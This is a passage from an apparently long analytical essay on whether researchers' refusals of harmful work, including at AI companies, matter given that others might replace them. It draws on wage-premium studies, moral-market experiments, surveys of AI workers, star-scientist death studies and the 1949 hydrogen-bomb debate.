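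Schneider and colleagues used a much broader sample of 32,638 observations from the Swiss labour force survey between 2010 and 2016. They asked 177 students to rate 20 industries from −1 (very moral) to 1 (very immoral). Tobacco manufacture scored 0.47. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, education, experience and region, they estimated that people in an industry with that rating earned about 35 per cent more an hour than people in a neutral one.

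The size of this premium is uncertain. When Schneider and colleagues weighted the data by industry size, their estimate fell by nearly half, which implies a premium of about 18 per cent for the same rating. In a revision under the same title, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) reported the premium per standard deviation of perceived immorality. It was 14.8 per cent with the original industries, but only 7.4 or 9.1 per cent, depending on who did the rating, when assistants who didn't know the study's purpose chose the industries. The industries the economists had picked as immoral included banking and lending, where pay may be high for reasons unrelated to conscience.

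A laboratory experiment used small labour markets to isolate the moral element. In each market, six participants competed over 15 rounds for jobs with six simulated employers, whose demand for workers fell as pay rose. The job was to advise a stranger which of ten options to choose. In some markets, the recommended option earned the stranger a franc and paid for a child's malaria treatment. In others, participants had to recommend the one option that earned the stranger nothing and took a treatment away, while assuring the stranger in writing that it would save the most children.

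Pay in the neutral markets settled near 2.90 francs. In the markets for dishonest advice it averaged 2.58 francs more, and the gap didn't close in later rounds, even though participants who held out could see others repeatedly earning the higher pay. The neutral markets converged on six filled jobs a round, while the dishonest ones averaged fewer than four. Refusal raised pay and reduced the number of jobs filled, as the formula predicts when demand responds to pay.

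The 2024 version adds an experiment in which the number of jobs filled was fixed. Participants could take jobs that involved telling Americans a falsehood about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Simulated workers would do any job that people wouldn't do for 15 francs, so all four jobs in each market went ahead in every round even if everyone refused. Refusal still raised the employer's costs. In the last five rounds, average pay was 1.59 times what participants in other markets got for making a true statement and moving donations in the opposite direction.

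Anyone who took one of the gun jobs could spend 0.20 francs to make the transfer smaller, so a participant who cared only about results had a reason to take the job and reduce the harm, much as MacAskill recommends. Yet among those who had behaved honestly in an earlier test, only 79 per cent offered to take the job in a typical round, compared with 97 per cent of those who had lied for money. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people dislike taking part in immoral work whether or not their absence prevents it. The sums were tiny, so the students' choices may not predict whether people would give up a career, but their behaviour is closer to that of Williams's George than to a calculation of consequences.

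British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International both thought their recruitment difficulties serious enough to disclose to shareholders, according to Schneider and colleagues. If the whole 35 per cent premium came from moral objections and the elasticity of labour demand were 0.5, a tobacco company would employ about 14 per cent fewer people than it would without the premium. With the 18 per cent premium, it would employ about 8 per cent fewer.

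The premium is a poor guide to how many people object, because it depends on how much pay it takes to persuade the last person the employer needs. It can be small even when disapproval of the work is widespread. In the laboratory with 50 posts and 60 qualified people, ten can object, however strongly, without the employer having to pay extra. If 20 object, the employer has to persuade ten of them, and pay may rise steeply.

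### What AI researchers' pay can show

In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely described researchers at the leading AI companies as irreplaceable for now and able to command "billion-dollar compensation packages". He doesn't name any recipients or say how many there are. If companies are offering anything like that, they evidently can't quickly hire equally good people for much less, which suggests that the supply of top researchers is inelastic. Lovely expects this to end if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

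A researcher's high pay doesn't prove that the work would stop without them. Pay could also rise because companies suddenly want many more researchers, even if plenty of people could eventually learn the job. To tell whether pay is high because researchers are hard to replace or because demand has jumped, an economist needs to see what happens when the supply of researchers changes for some unrelated reason.

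A very large salary can also reflect a small difference in ability. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing for research, and one researcher would get 1 per cent more out of it than the next best candidate. Hiring her is worth about $100 million a year to the company, even though it would still get 99 per cent of the result without her. A refusal may therefore cost the employer a great deal of money but barely slow the work.

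A company may make a researcher a huge offer partly to keep her away from a rival, so the size of the offer doesn't show much about whether the field as a whole could replace her. Offers to a few stars are also weak evidence about the hundreds of other people an AI company needs, who may be easier to replace.

Pay also doesn't show what researchers would give up for their principles. Lovely recounts that when DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they turned down a Facebook offer worth twice as much to them because they didn't think Mark Zuckerberg shared their ethical concerns about AI. Google agreed to an independent ethics board, which met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to break away from Google. According to a New York Times report that Lovely quotes, Google responded by raising the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

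## Experiments and surveys on the replacement excuse

In the economic model, the supply of substitutes depends on pay, but people's willingness to take a job may also depend on what they think others will do. A chemist who would refuse a weapons post if her refusal kept it empty might accept it if she heard that five other people had applied. If enough people reason like her, the replacement excuse itself increases the number of substitutes. Economists have tested this by offering people small sums to do harm.

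### Mice and markets

The best-known of these experiments, reported in Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), was designed to study markets and bears only partly on replacement. Participants chose between money and the life of a mouse. According to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013), each participant controlled the fate of one mouse and watched a video of a mouse dying. Some decided alone whether to take €10 and let their mouse die. Others bargained with a single buyer, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. A third group traded in a market of seven buyers and nine sellers.

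Just over 45 per cent of participants who decided alone accepted money to let a mouse die. Participants were substantially more willing to do so in both markets, and in the larger one the price of a mouse's life fell steeply. *Markets Tempt*, a personal web page that quotes the paper, reports that 22.2 per cent never traded in the two-person market and 24.1 per cent never traded in the larger one. In another version, people decided alone about a range of sums, and 27.1 per cent refused even €50.

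In the two-person market, nobody could replace a seller who refused, so the mouse lived. In the larger market, at most seven of the nine sellers could make a deal. If the buyers could easily find other willing sellers, one seller's refusal changed which mouse died but not how many. Since willingness to let a mouse die rose in both markets, the replacement excuse can't explain all of the rise.

Economists also dispute that markets caused the difference between people deciding alone and people trading. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2013) argue that the results support the opposite conclusion, because the person deciding alone can take or leave a fixed price, which they consider more like a real market. A more damaging problem is that participants decided once when alone but repeatedly in the markets. When other economists had people repeat both kinds of decision, the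 difference disappeared. The falling price is also weak evidence, because nine sellers competing for seven buyers would probably push down the price of anything.

### One taker is enough

A later experiment isolated the excuse by changing only whether one person's refusal could save anything. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Members chose at the same time, and each got €10 for agreeing to the killing and nothing for refusing. If even one agreed, all eight mice died. (A laboratory had bred the mice for research it could not use them in, and would otherwise have gassed them all. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

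Of the people who decided alone whether to take money in exchange for a mouse's death, 46.0 per cent took it. In groups of eight, where one member taking the money was enough to kill all eight mice, 58.6 per cent took it, and every mouse died. That rule accounts for most of the extra deaths, because even if group members had taken the money only as often as people deciding alone, all eight would have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred. The excuse's effect is the rise of 12.6 percentage points in the share who took the money, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The rise may understate that effect, since a group member who refused had a small chance of saving eight mice instead of one.

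Falk and colleagues got a clearer result in 2017 with new participants and a charity donation in place of mice. Participants deciding alone could keep €10 or give it up to have €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if everyone gave up the money and nothing if anyone kept it. The share who kept the €10 was 39.7 per cent among those deciding alone and 58.3 per cent in groups (p = 0.004). At least one person in every group kept the money, so no group made a donation.

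The groups then learned that somebody had destroyed their donation, and they unexpectedly got to decide again. The share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. Among people who made both decisions alone, it rose by less than one point.

In a third version, the members of 30 groups decided one at a time, each knowing what the earlier ones had done. This is closer to a job offer that passes from one candidate to the next. About 32 per cent of members took the money when nobody before them had, compared with about 95 per cent once somebody had. Only two groups saved their donation.

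In the first round, first movers behaved much like people deciding alone, and 43.3 per cent took the money. They may have hoped that others would follow their example. On average, they estimated a 31.3 per cent chance that all seven others would refuse. Of the 17 groups whose first member refused, two (11.8 per cent) kept the donation intact. In the second round, 76.7 per cent of first movers took the money.

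Most participants in these experiments seem to have cared whether their refusal would work, but a minority refused even when they thought it wouldn't. In the mouse groups, 17.9 per cent of those who thought they had no chance of being pivotal turned down the €10. In the charity groups, three of 17 did. They acted as Solzhenitsyn's principle requires, as did the Swiss students who declined immoral jobs that simulated workers would fill.

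### How the excuse produces substitutes

Falk and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Let c be how bad a person would feel about the deaths of the eight mice, measured in multiples of what €10 is worth to them. Let p be the chance they give to being pivotal, which here means the chance that all seven others refuse. Taking the money is worth 1 − c. Refusing is worth −(1 − p) × c, because the mice die anyway unless all the others refuse. So a person who looks only at consequences refuses if

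p × c > 1.

Someone with a c of 4 would refuse €10 if she were sure of being pivotal. With the same values, she would take it if she thought her chance of being pivotal was below one in four.

The loop arises because p depends on what everyone else does. If a few people would take the money even when deciding alone, the others are less likely to be pivotal. Some of those with a c just above 1 then take the money too, which further lowers everyone's chance of being pivotal and leads people with stronger objections to take it as well.

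Falk and colleagues used participants' choices and beliefs to estimate how c varies between people. They also estimated that 13.6 per cent refuse whatever they expect others to do. These estimates let us follow the loop step by step. Everyone first assumes they are pivotal, then at each later step corrects that belief to match what people did at the step before.

| Step | Chance of being pivotal that people assume | Share who take the money |
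|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9% |
| 2 | 52% | 22% |
| 3 | 17% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 86% |

At the start, more than nine in ten people were willing to refuse. By the fourth step, only those who refuse unconditionally still do so, though nobody has come to care less about mice. The replacement excuse is now true, because a refusal has about a one-in-a-million chance of saving any mice.

The real participants didn't get that far, probably because they overestimated their influence. In the first round of the charity experiment, they thought their chance of being pivotal was far higher than the true figure of about 0.2 per cent. Their average estimate fell in the second round, and those whose estimates fell most were the most likely to take the money. A drop of ten percentage points in the estimate was associated with a rise of about four points in the chance of taking it. Teaching people realistic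 odds therefore made the outcome worse, which is a problem for anyone who wants researchers to judge their own replaceability more accurately.

In the mouse experiment, participants who thought their choice was unlikely to decide the outcome were much more likely to take the money, but they stated this belief after choosing, so some may have adjusted it to excuse themselves. Falk and colleagues checked this by asking 87 uninvolved people to predict the charity results. Their average prediction was close to the participants' own, which makes widespread self-deception less likely. But selfish people may simply expect others to be selfish, in which case the belief would not be causing the choice. The experiment also had no condition that tested the model's prediction that only about 9 per cent of people deciding alone would let eight mice die for €10.

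### Whether a norm can stop the loop

A norm that condemns the act could interrupt this process if it makes people feel worse about taking part or leads them to expect more refusals. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments on whether people use the excuse to justify selfish acts when a competitor might step in. They describe their data as consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits the excuse's effect. The 2017 working paper of the same title made a stronger claim. It reported that participants did not use the excuse where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but that where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise do so.

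The model of the mouse groups suggests why a norm might have a large effect, and when it would have none. Suppose the norm makes everyone feel twice as bad about the deaths, doubling each c. If people first believe they are pivotal, about 2.5 per cent take the money at the first step, and the share settles at around 5 per cent instead of climbing to 86. Nearly two thirds of groups would then save their mice. But if people first expect almost everyone to take the money, almost everyone still does, because doubling c makes little difference when the chance of being pivotal is one in a million. Both outcomes sustain themselves, so the norm helps only if people can see that others mean to follow it.

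That may be why agreeing with a norm isn't always enough. In another market experiment, where traders could make several deals, moral restraint disappeared when the replacement excuse was available. The participants agreed with a norm against using the excuse, so they evidently had moral standards, but they may have expected each other to trade regardless.

Glover's spiral can therefore lead to more refusals or fewer. A colleague who sees someone openly turn down the work has reason to expect more refusals, but if a replacement starts the next morning, she has reason to expect fewer. In the charity groups that decided in sequence, people responded to both kinds of information, and almost no one refused after seeing a single taker.

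### From ten euros to a career

People also use the excuse for much larger decisions than these. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide losses at the energy company Enron. He said that if he had objected, the company would have "just found another CFO", though he added that this didn't excuse him. They also cite interviews with German doctors who had selected prisoners for death at Auschwitz, many of whom said that the killing would have continued without them. Fastow and the doctors gave these explanations afterwards, so the excuse may have comforted them without leading them to take part.

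The experiments are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because they make replacement easier than almost any employer could. If seven members of a group refuse, the eighth can still do all the harm, whereas a laboratory with few spare candidates soon runs short. A researcher's refusal there is more likely to change the outcome than a refusal in a mouse group, so the loop should be weaker.

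Money may push the other way, because the outcome in the model depends on how bad people feel relative to what they are paid. Falk and colleagues put the average moral cost of killing eight mice at about €71, or seven times the payment. A researcher who gives up a salary of $500,000 would need to feel very strongly to reach the same ratio. But the harm she worries about may be far greater, and nobody has measured how the two grow together.

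Participants also collected their pay in sealed envelopes, so neither the other participants nor the staff handing over the money knew how much they had earned. A researcher's friends know where she works, and if they disapprove, she may find the excuse harder to use than an anonymous student did. If most of her friends work at the same company, they may offer her the excuse themselves. The students had also just seen what would happen to the mouse, whereas someone who improves one component of a weapon or an AI model can also tell herself that the harm may never happen, or that other people will be responsible for how the system is used.

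### Surveys of technical workers

Surveys reach the people whose careers are at stake, though they mostly record opinions. The older ones concern military work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2020 that most of the American AI professionals it surveyed were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and were more willing if the project had a humanitarian use. In 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues published a survey of 524 researchers who had presented work at leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military applications, particularly logistics.

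These answers suggest that the pool of substitutes depends heavily on the task. A defence ministry that struggles to hire people for autonomous weapons may have no trouble hiring them for supply software, and it could try to divide a weapons project into parts that look like supply software. But both surveys are too old to show what AI researchers think in 2026.

More recent evidence covers AI researchers' worries better than it covers what they would refuse to do. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers into topics. Malicious use came up in 10.6 per cent of answers, and most respondents were more concerned with everyday problems in how people use AI than with human extinction. A call to refuse work because it might end humanity would therefore start with limited support among researchers in general. Staff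 at frontier AI companies may well differ. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government, which found significant safety concerns among workers at some of the leading companies. One of the report's co-authors said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate", but that doesn't show how many workers shared it.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey published in October 2026, in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. The headline calls these safety concerns, but the question also covered capability and accuracy, so someone who once let an exaggerated claim about a product pass would count. 54 per cent said it had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 per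 cent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing shares in the company.

The survey comes from a firm called Movchan Agency, which published it on its own website. It is unclear who answered, how the agency found them or who paid for the work. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about grievances, which may have inflated the 82 per cent figure. The respondents are described as "AI workers", but it's also unclear whether any of them train frontier models. The result is a reason to run a better survey, but it can't support a claim about OpenAI or Anthropic.

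Taken at face value, the survey also shows that people's actions can differ widely from their opinions. Mousicos reports that 72 per cent of respondents would personally support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. Since 82 per cent had kept quiet in a meeting, more than half must have given both answers. People who find it too risky to speak up in a meeting may find it even harder to resign. Falk and colleagues similarly doubt surveys in which many people claim to follow moral rules regardless of the results, because few people did so in their experiments, where the consequences were real.

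Surveys of people's intentions can therefore overstate how many would refuse. They can also understate the number if those intentions depend on what colleagues do. Someone who says in a survey that she would stay might leave if she learned that half her team was leaving. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to survey people, tell some of them how their colleagues had answered, and then follow everyone to see who turned down work.

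The loop is harder to escape when objectors keep quiet. If most of a company's staff privately favoured a pause, each of them would see few objectors and conclude that refusing was pointless. An anonymous ballot could correct that belief without changing anyone's opinion of the work. But if the ballot showed that objectors really were few, publishing the result would help the employer.

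## What happens to research when scientists are lost

Economists have studied what happened after scientists suddenly died or lost their posts, because surveys and small experiments can't show whether substitutes would do the work as well and as soon.

Sudden deaths, such as fatal heart attacks, are a better test of what happens when a laboratory loses a researcher than ordinary resignations, because they have nothing to do with how the project was going. People often resign when a project is already failing, so if the laboratory's output then falls, the departure may be a result of the trouble rather than its cause.

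Output might still have changed for other reasons, so economists also track similar scientists who didn't lose a colleague. Suppose scientists who lose a colleague go from ten articles a year to eight, while comparable scientists go from ten to nine. The death then reduced output by one article a year, because output would have fallen by the other article anyway. Economists call this method difference in differences, and most of the studies below use some version of it.

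### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began to remove Jewish scholars from German universities. Within about a year it had dismissed some 18 per cent of the country's mathematics professors, including several of the most eminent, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to how their research was going. The economist Fabian Waldinger based a series of studies on these uneven losses.

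*Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the dismissals of professors to estimate how much the quality of a mathematics faculty affects its doctoral students. Raising quality by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely faculties differ) made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. The dismissals did the most harm to students of highly cited professors.

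The professors who kept their posts fared differently. In *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that losing department colleagues, even very good ones, made those who remained less productive. An earlier version of the paper offers an explanation: established professors depend on co-authors, who may work anywhere, whereas students depend on the department because they don't yet have a network elsewhere.

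Waldinger's third study, *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), compares losing scientists with losing buildings. Allied bombing damaged some departments' facilities and spared others, again for reasons that had little to do with their research. Waldinger estimates that losing 10 per cent of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. The departments recovered from the bombing but did not recover from the dismissals, even in the long run.

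Departments suffered for a long time even though the professors who stayed were unaffected, because they lost what the dismissed scientists would have produced and had to find successors. Waldinger found that losing a star did far more damage than losing an ordinary scientist, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department without one hires weaker people, who in turn attract weaker people. The posts may all be filled within a few years, so counting only vacancies would make the dismissed scientists seem easier to replace than they were.

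Laboratories in the 1930s used much cheaper equipment than many do now. A company that trains AI models on billions of dollars' worth of chips might suffer more from losing the chips than a German chemistry department did from losing its building. The war in Ukraine is a more recent example, but it is harder to interpret. Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers after the Russian invasion. About 5 per cent of the most prolific were publishing with a foreign affiliation, but 22 per cent of the top universities had also suffered physical destruction, and joint work with Russians had dropped by more than 40 per cent. We can't tell from the overall fall how much each of these losses contributed.

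### When a co-author dies

If established scientists depend more on co-authors than on nearby colleagues, a co-author's death should hurt their research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, tested this with 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger. They followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors and matched nearly all of them with similar researchers whose eminent co-author had survived.

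The co-authors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and showed no sign of recovering. The loss was modest for each co-author, but the average star had 47 of them. If each lost 5 per cent, the total would be more than two people's entire output, on top of whatever the star would have written.

The pattern doesn't fit well with the obvious explanation that a team had lost a skill it needed. On average, more than nine years had passed since a co-author's last article with the star. Even those with no recent joint article saw their independent output fall by about 8 per cent. Close collaborators were affected only slightly more than casual ones, and seem to have found other partners for some of their work.

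Azoulay and his team also tested whether the stars had mattered because they could help colleagues get grants. The fall was no larger when a star had ties to the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It was larger when the star's co-authors worked on similar topics to the star. The team concludes that these scientists had lost a source of ideas they couldn't replace.

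The loss also took three or four years to become statistically clear. The survivors could keep using the star's last ideas for a while, and NIH grants typically run three to five years. By the same logic, an employer with a deadline next spring might barely notice losing its best theorist, though its work five years later would be poorer.

Inventors resemble the staff of a technology company more than medical professors do. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to see what happened when an inventor died young. A draft by Jaravel and colleagues reports 4,714 deaths. According to their appendix, they counted only people who died at 60 or younger and left at least one co-inventor.

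Eight years after an inventor died, the co-inventors were earning 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down by 15 per cent. Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption at the firm as the main cause. The effect came from close-knit teams, whose members had become more valuable to each other as they worked together. A replacement can be as talented as the person who died but lack that shared experience.

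### What employers pay to fill the gap

The most direct evidence on employers comes from ordinary firms. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining used German employment records to study about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers. After a death, the remaining workers' wages rose on average, and they became more likely to stay. According to an earlier version of the paper, this lasted for several years. A death wouldn't affect anyone else's pay if firms could hire an identical replacement the next day at the going wage. Firms evidently found it easier to rely on the workers they had than to find new ones.

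The increase went to colleagues in the same occupation, who could take over the dead person's tasks. When the person who died was highly skilled or specialised, the wages of colleagues in other occupations fell. Presumably their work was worth less without the missing skill, just as a machine operator's work would be worth less if the only person who could repair the machine had gone.

Replacing someone cost more where skills were specialised and few suitable workers were available locally, as the elasticity formula predicts. A later version of the paper, by Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), estimates that the costs of replacing an existing worker are large. That undermines the premise that a substitute would do the work as well and as soon. But the firms in the sample mostly paid more and carried on, so the finding doesn't show that the work stops.

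### Newcomers take over the field

All these studies follow people or institutions close to the loss. Someone worried about a technology cares more about whether the whole field slows down. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined this using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active. About two fifths died suddenly and most of the others after a long illness, and the main results held for both groups.

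They needed to define a field without assuming that its members knew each other. For each article that the star had led in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to find other articles on similar topics based on keywords, titles and abstracts. They treated each cluster as a small field, then compared 3,076 of these with 31,142 similar fields in which the leading scientist was still alive.

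After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer articles in the field than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The second group was much bigger, so its smaller percentage outweighed the first:

| Who published | Share of articles before the death | Change in their output | Effect on the field's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former collaborators | 11% | −20.7% | −2.3 points |
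| Everyone else | 89% | +8.6% | +7.7 points |

The two effects add up to a rise of about 5 per cent, close to the 5.2 per cent that Azoulay and colleagues estimated directly. Their estimate is imprecise enough that the rise could be due to chance. By the fifth year, the newcomers' extra articles fully made up for those the collaborators were no longer writing.

Most of the extra articles came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the field while the star was alive. The number of articles by non-collaborators that ended up among the most-cited 1 per cent in medicine rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't grow.

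Few of the 452 stars could have blocked outsiders directly, since only three had recently sat on an NIH grant panel and only three had edited a journal. The influx was larger where the star had been especially eminent, which suggests that outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to compete with the star. But there was no clear influx where many of the star's former collaborators sat on grant panels. This makes the effect of an eminent researcher's refusal harder to predict. She might slow her own team while encouraging outsiders to enter the field, and they might do better work than she would have.

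However, the newcomers drew on research from outside the field to work on its main questions, rather than continuing the star's programme. Most of the growth came from articles that didn't cite the star. Someone who objects to one particular method might count that as success, but it would be little comfort to someone who objects to the goal, such as building a weapon, because others could still reach it by a different method.

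Two features of the study limit what it implies about refusal. First, the counts leave out the star's own articles, so they show only that newcomers made up for the collaborators' lost work, not that they replaced what the star would have written. Second, the life sciences consist of thousands of small, fairly independent fields that an outsider can enter with an ordinary laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to differently structured fields such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a handful of large teams do all the work. Nuclear weapons research and the training of frontier AI models look more like particle physics. An outsider with a good idea can't easily pursue it there, so the people already working in these fields may be harder to replace.

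The star studies therefore don't contradict each other. A star's collaborators can suffer a permanent loss even if the field recovers, because the recovery comes from other people. The German departments' losses lasted for decades for a similar reason. Talented young chemists had no need to join a weakened department when they could join a stronger one, perhaps in another country.

### When a rival gains what an employer loses

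Many of the dismissed Germans went abroad and kept working. By 1944, about 133,000 German Jewish émigrés had fled to the United States, including some 2,400 academics, according to a review of *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014). That paper measures how the émigré chemists affected American invention. It uses chemists because they patent a lot. Émigré physicists, some of whom worked on the Manhattan Project, produced knowledge that was often secret and rarely patented, according to a research brief published by the Cato Institute.

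Moser and colleagues compared American patenting in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 per cent more in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom in America anyway, so the economists did a second analysis based only on what the dismissed chemists had worked on before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career. The increase was still substantial.

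The increase in American invention in the arriving experts' fields came mainly from new researchers entering those fields. American inventors who already worked in them didn't become more productive. An arriving expert can therefore add far more than her own output to a rival, because she shows others that a field is worth joining and how to start.

An opponent of the Nazis would have welcomed this transfer. A researcher who leaves one AI company over the dangers of the technology and joins another may have much less reason to welcome a similar transfer, since her new employer could gain more than her old one loses.

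### Discoveries that several people make

Rivals can sometimes make the same discovery without the émigré. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary knowledge, somebody is likely to make the next discovery or invention.

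In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 multiple discoveries, meaning those made independently by more than one person. Of these, 179 involved two discoverers and the rest involved three to nine. He argued that many discoveries with a single author would also have been multiple if news of the first hadn't persuaded others to stop. This applied to great scientists too. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, but his co-discoverers were many different people. In Merton's view, a genius is someone whose work it would take a considerable number of others to duplicate.

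This fits the studies of star deaths quite well. Each of Kelvin's discoveries might have been replaceable even though no single substitute would have made them all. But a list of discoveries made independently by more than one person can't show what share of all discoveries would have happened anyway, because nobody can list the ones that only one person would have made. Some of the independent discoveries also came years apart, so a refusal could still cause a long delay even if someone else eventually made the same discovery.

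In AI, the gap between competitors gives a rough idea of how long that delay might be. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score of a model's capabilities. In January 2026 it estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. That gap may have changed since then, and the gap between the leading American companies is often smaller.

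Suppose resignations would set the leading company back by a year, and its nearest rival is seven months behind. The rival would reach the same point seven months later than the leader would have, so the frontier would be delayed by seven months. If the resignations set the leader back by only three months, the delay would be three months. In general, the delay is the smaller of the leader's setback and the rival's lag, so when rivals are months behind, losing one team can delay the frontier by months at most.

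That limit assumes the rival would have kept up the same pace alone. Followers learn a good deal from the leader's publications and products, and some train their models on the leader's outputs. Without a leader to copy, a company seven months behind might need much longer than seven months to reach the same point. The limit can also overstate the delay that resignations cause, since the rival may catch up sooner if the researchers join it. It does not cover refusals that spread to every team at once.

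### How a death differs from a refusal

Some differences make a death more damaging to a project than a resignation. A researcher who resigns can explain her work to her successor before she leaves, and may answer questions afterwards. The co-authors in these studies had no such help. People who refuse may also be less important to their teams, on average, than the star scientists whose deaths economists chose to study.

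Other differences could make a resignation more disruptive than a death. A researcher who resigns can choose to leave when the project needs her most, and she can say why she is leaving. When a biologist dies, her colleagues have no new reason to doubt that their work is morally right, and most carry on with it. If she resigns in protest, some may follow her, and applicants who hear about it may look elsewhere. The percentages above don't include these effects.

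Deaths also come one at a time, so even the largest study shows only what happens when a field loses one leading scientist and everyone else in it remains willing to work. The German dismissals removed many people at once, so they are closer in scale to a mass resignation, but the government chose who left. Those dismissed had not agreed among themselves to go, and they had no demand the government could meet to bring them back.

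Studies of lost scientists also miss every case in which a threat to resign succeeded, because then nobody left.

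## Scientists' opposition to the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

In October 1949 the American government's scientific advisers told it not to build the hydrogen bomb. Unlike Rotblat, who had left a project that was certain to continue, they objected while the decision was still open. Three months later the government decided to go ahead. It then struggled to recruit the physicists it wanted, and supporters of the bomb accused their reluctant colleagues of delaying it.

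An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, whereas a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light ones. Manhattan Project physicists had discussed such a weapon, which they called the Super, since 1942. They hoped to use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, enough that it would keep burning by itself. If that worked, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium.

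*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989) shows how little work anyone did on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, in the late 1940s. The physicist Edward Teller, its most consistent supporter, later counted three senior people who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949: one for eight months, one for a month, and himself for about two months. As late as 23 August 1949, he put the Super last on a list of subjects for a Los Alamos meeting.

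### The advisers' answer

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. An American plane picked up debris from the test in September. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build a hydrogen bomb. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez lobbied for the bomb in Washington. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to pursue it. The committee consisted of nine scientists and engineers and was chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

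Eight of the nine met at the end of October. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight would endorse such an effort. They disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the bomb:

- Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment. They wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", because using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. If the Soviets used one, America's atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals.
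- Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and they made America's commitment depend on the Soviet response. They thought existing instruments could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

The committee's members opposed the Super, but not weapons work in general. They asked the commission to study how to produce more material for atomic bombs and to work harder on battlefield versions. Most of them had also backed slow research on the Super since 1947. As Galison and Bernstein point out, they never explained why they turned against it only when others proposed a crash programme.

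David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, recorded in his diary that Rabi expected the government to go ahead with the bomb, so the "only question is who will be willing to join in it". Conant replied that whether the decision lasted would depend on how the country saw the moral issue.

### Truman decides

The commission sided with its advisers by three votes to two. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the advisers' moral argument in a letter to President Truman. He asked what the ethical difference was if 143 atomic bombs could scorch the same thousand square miles as one Super. Lee DuBridge, one of the six, answered this kind of objection without claiming that atomic bombs were moral. He saw no reason to make America's moral position worse if it was already bad.

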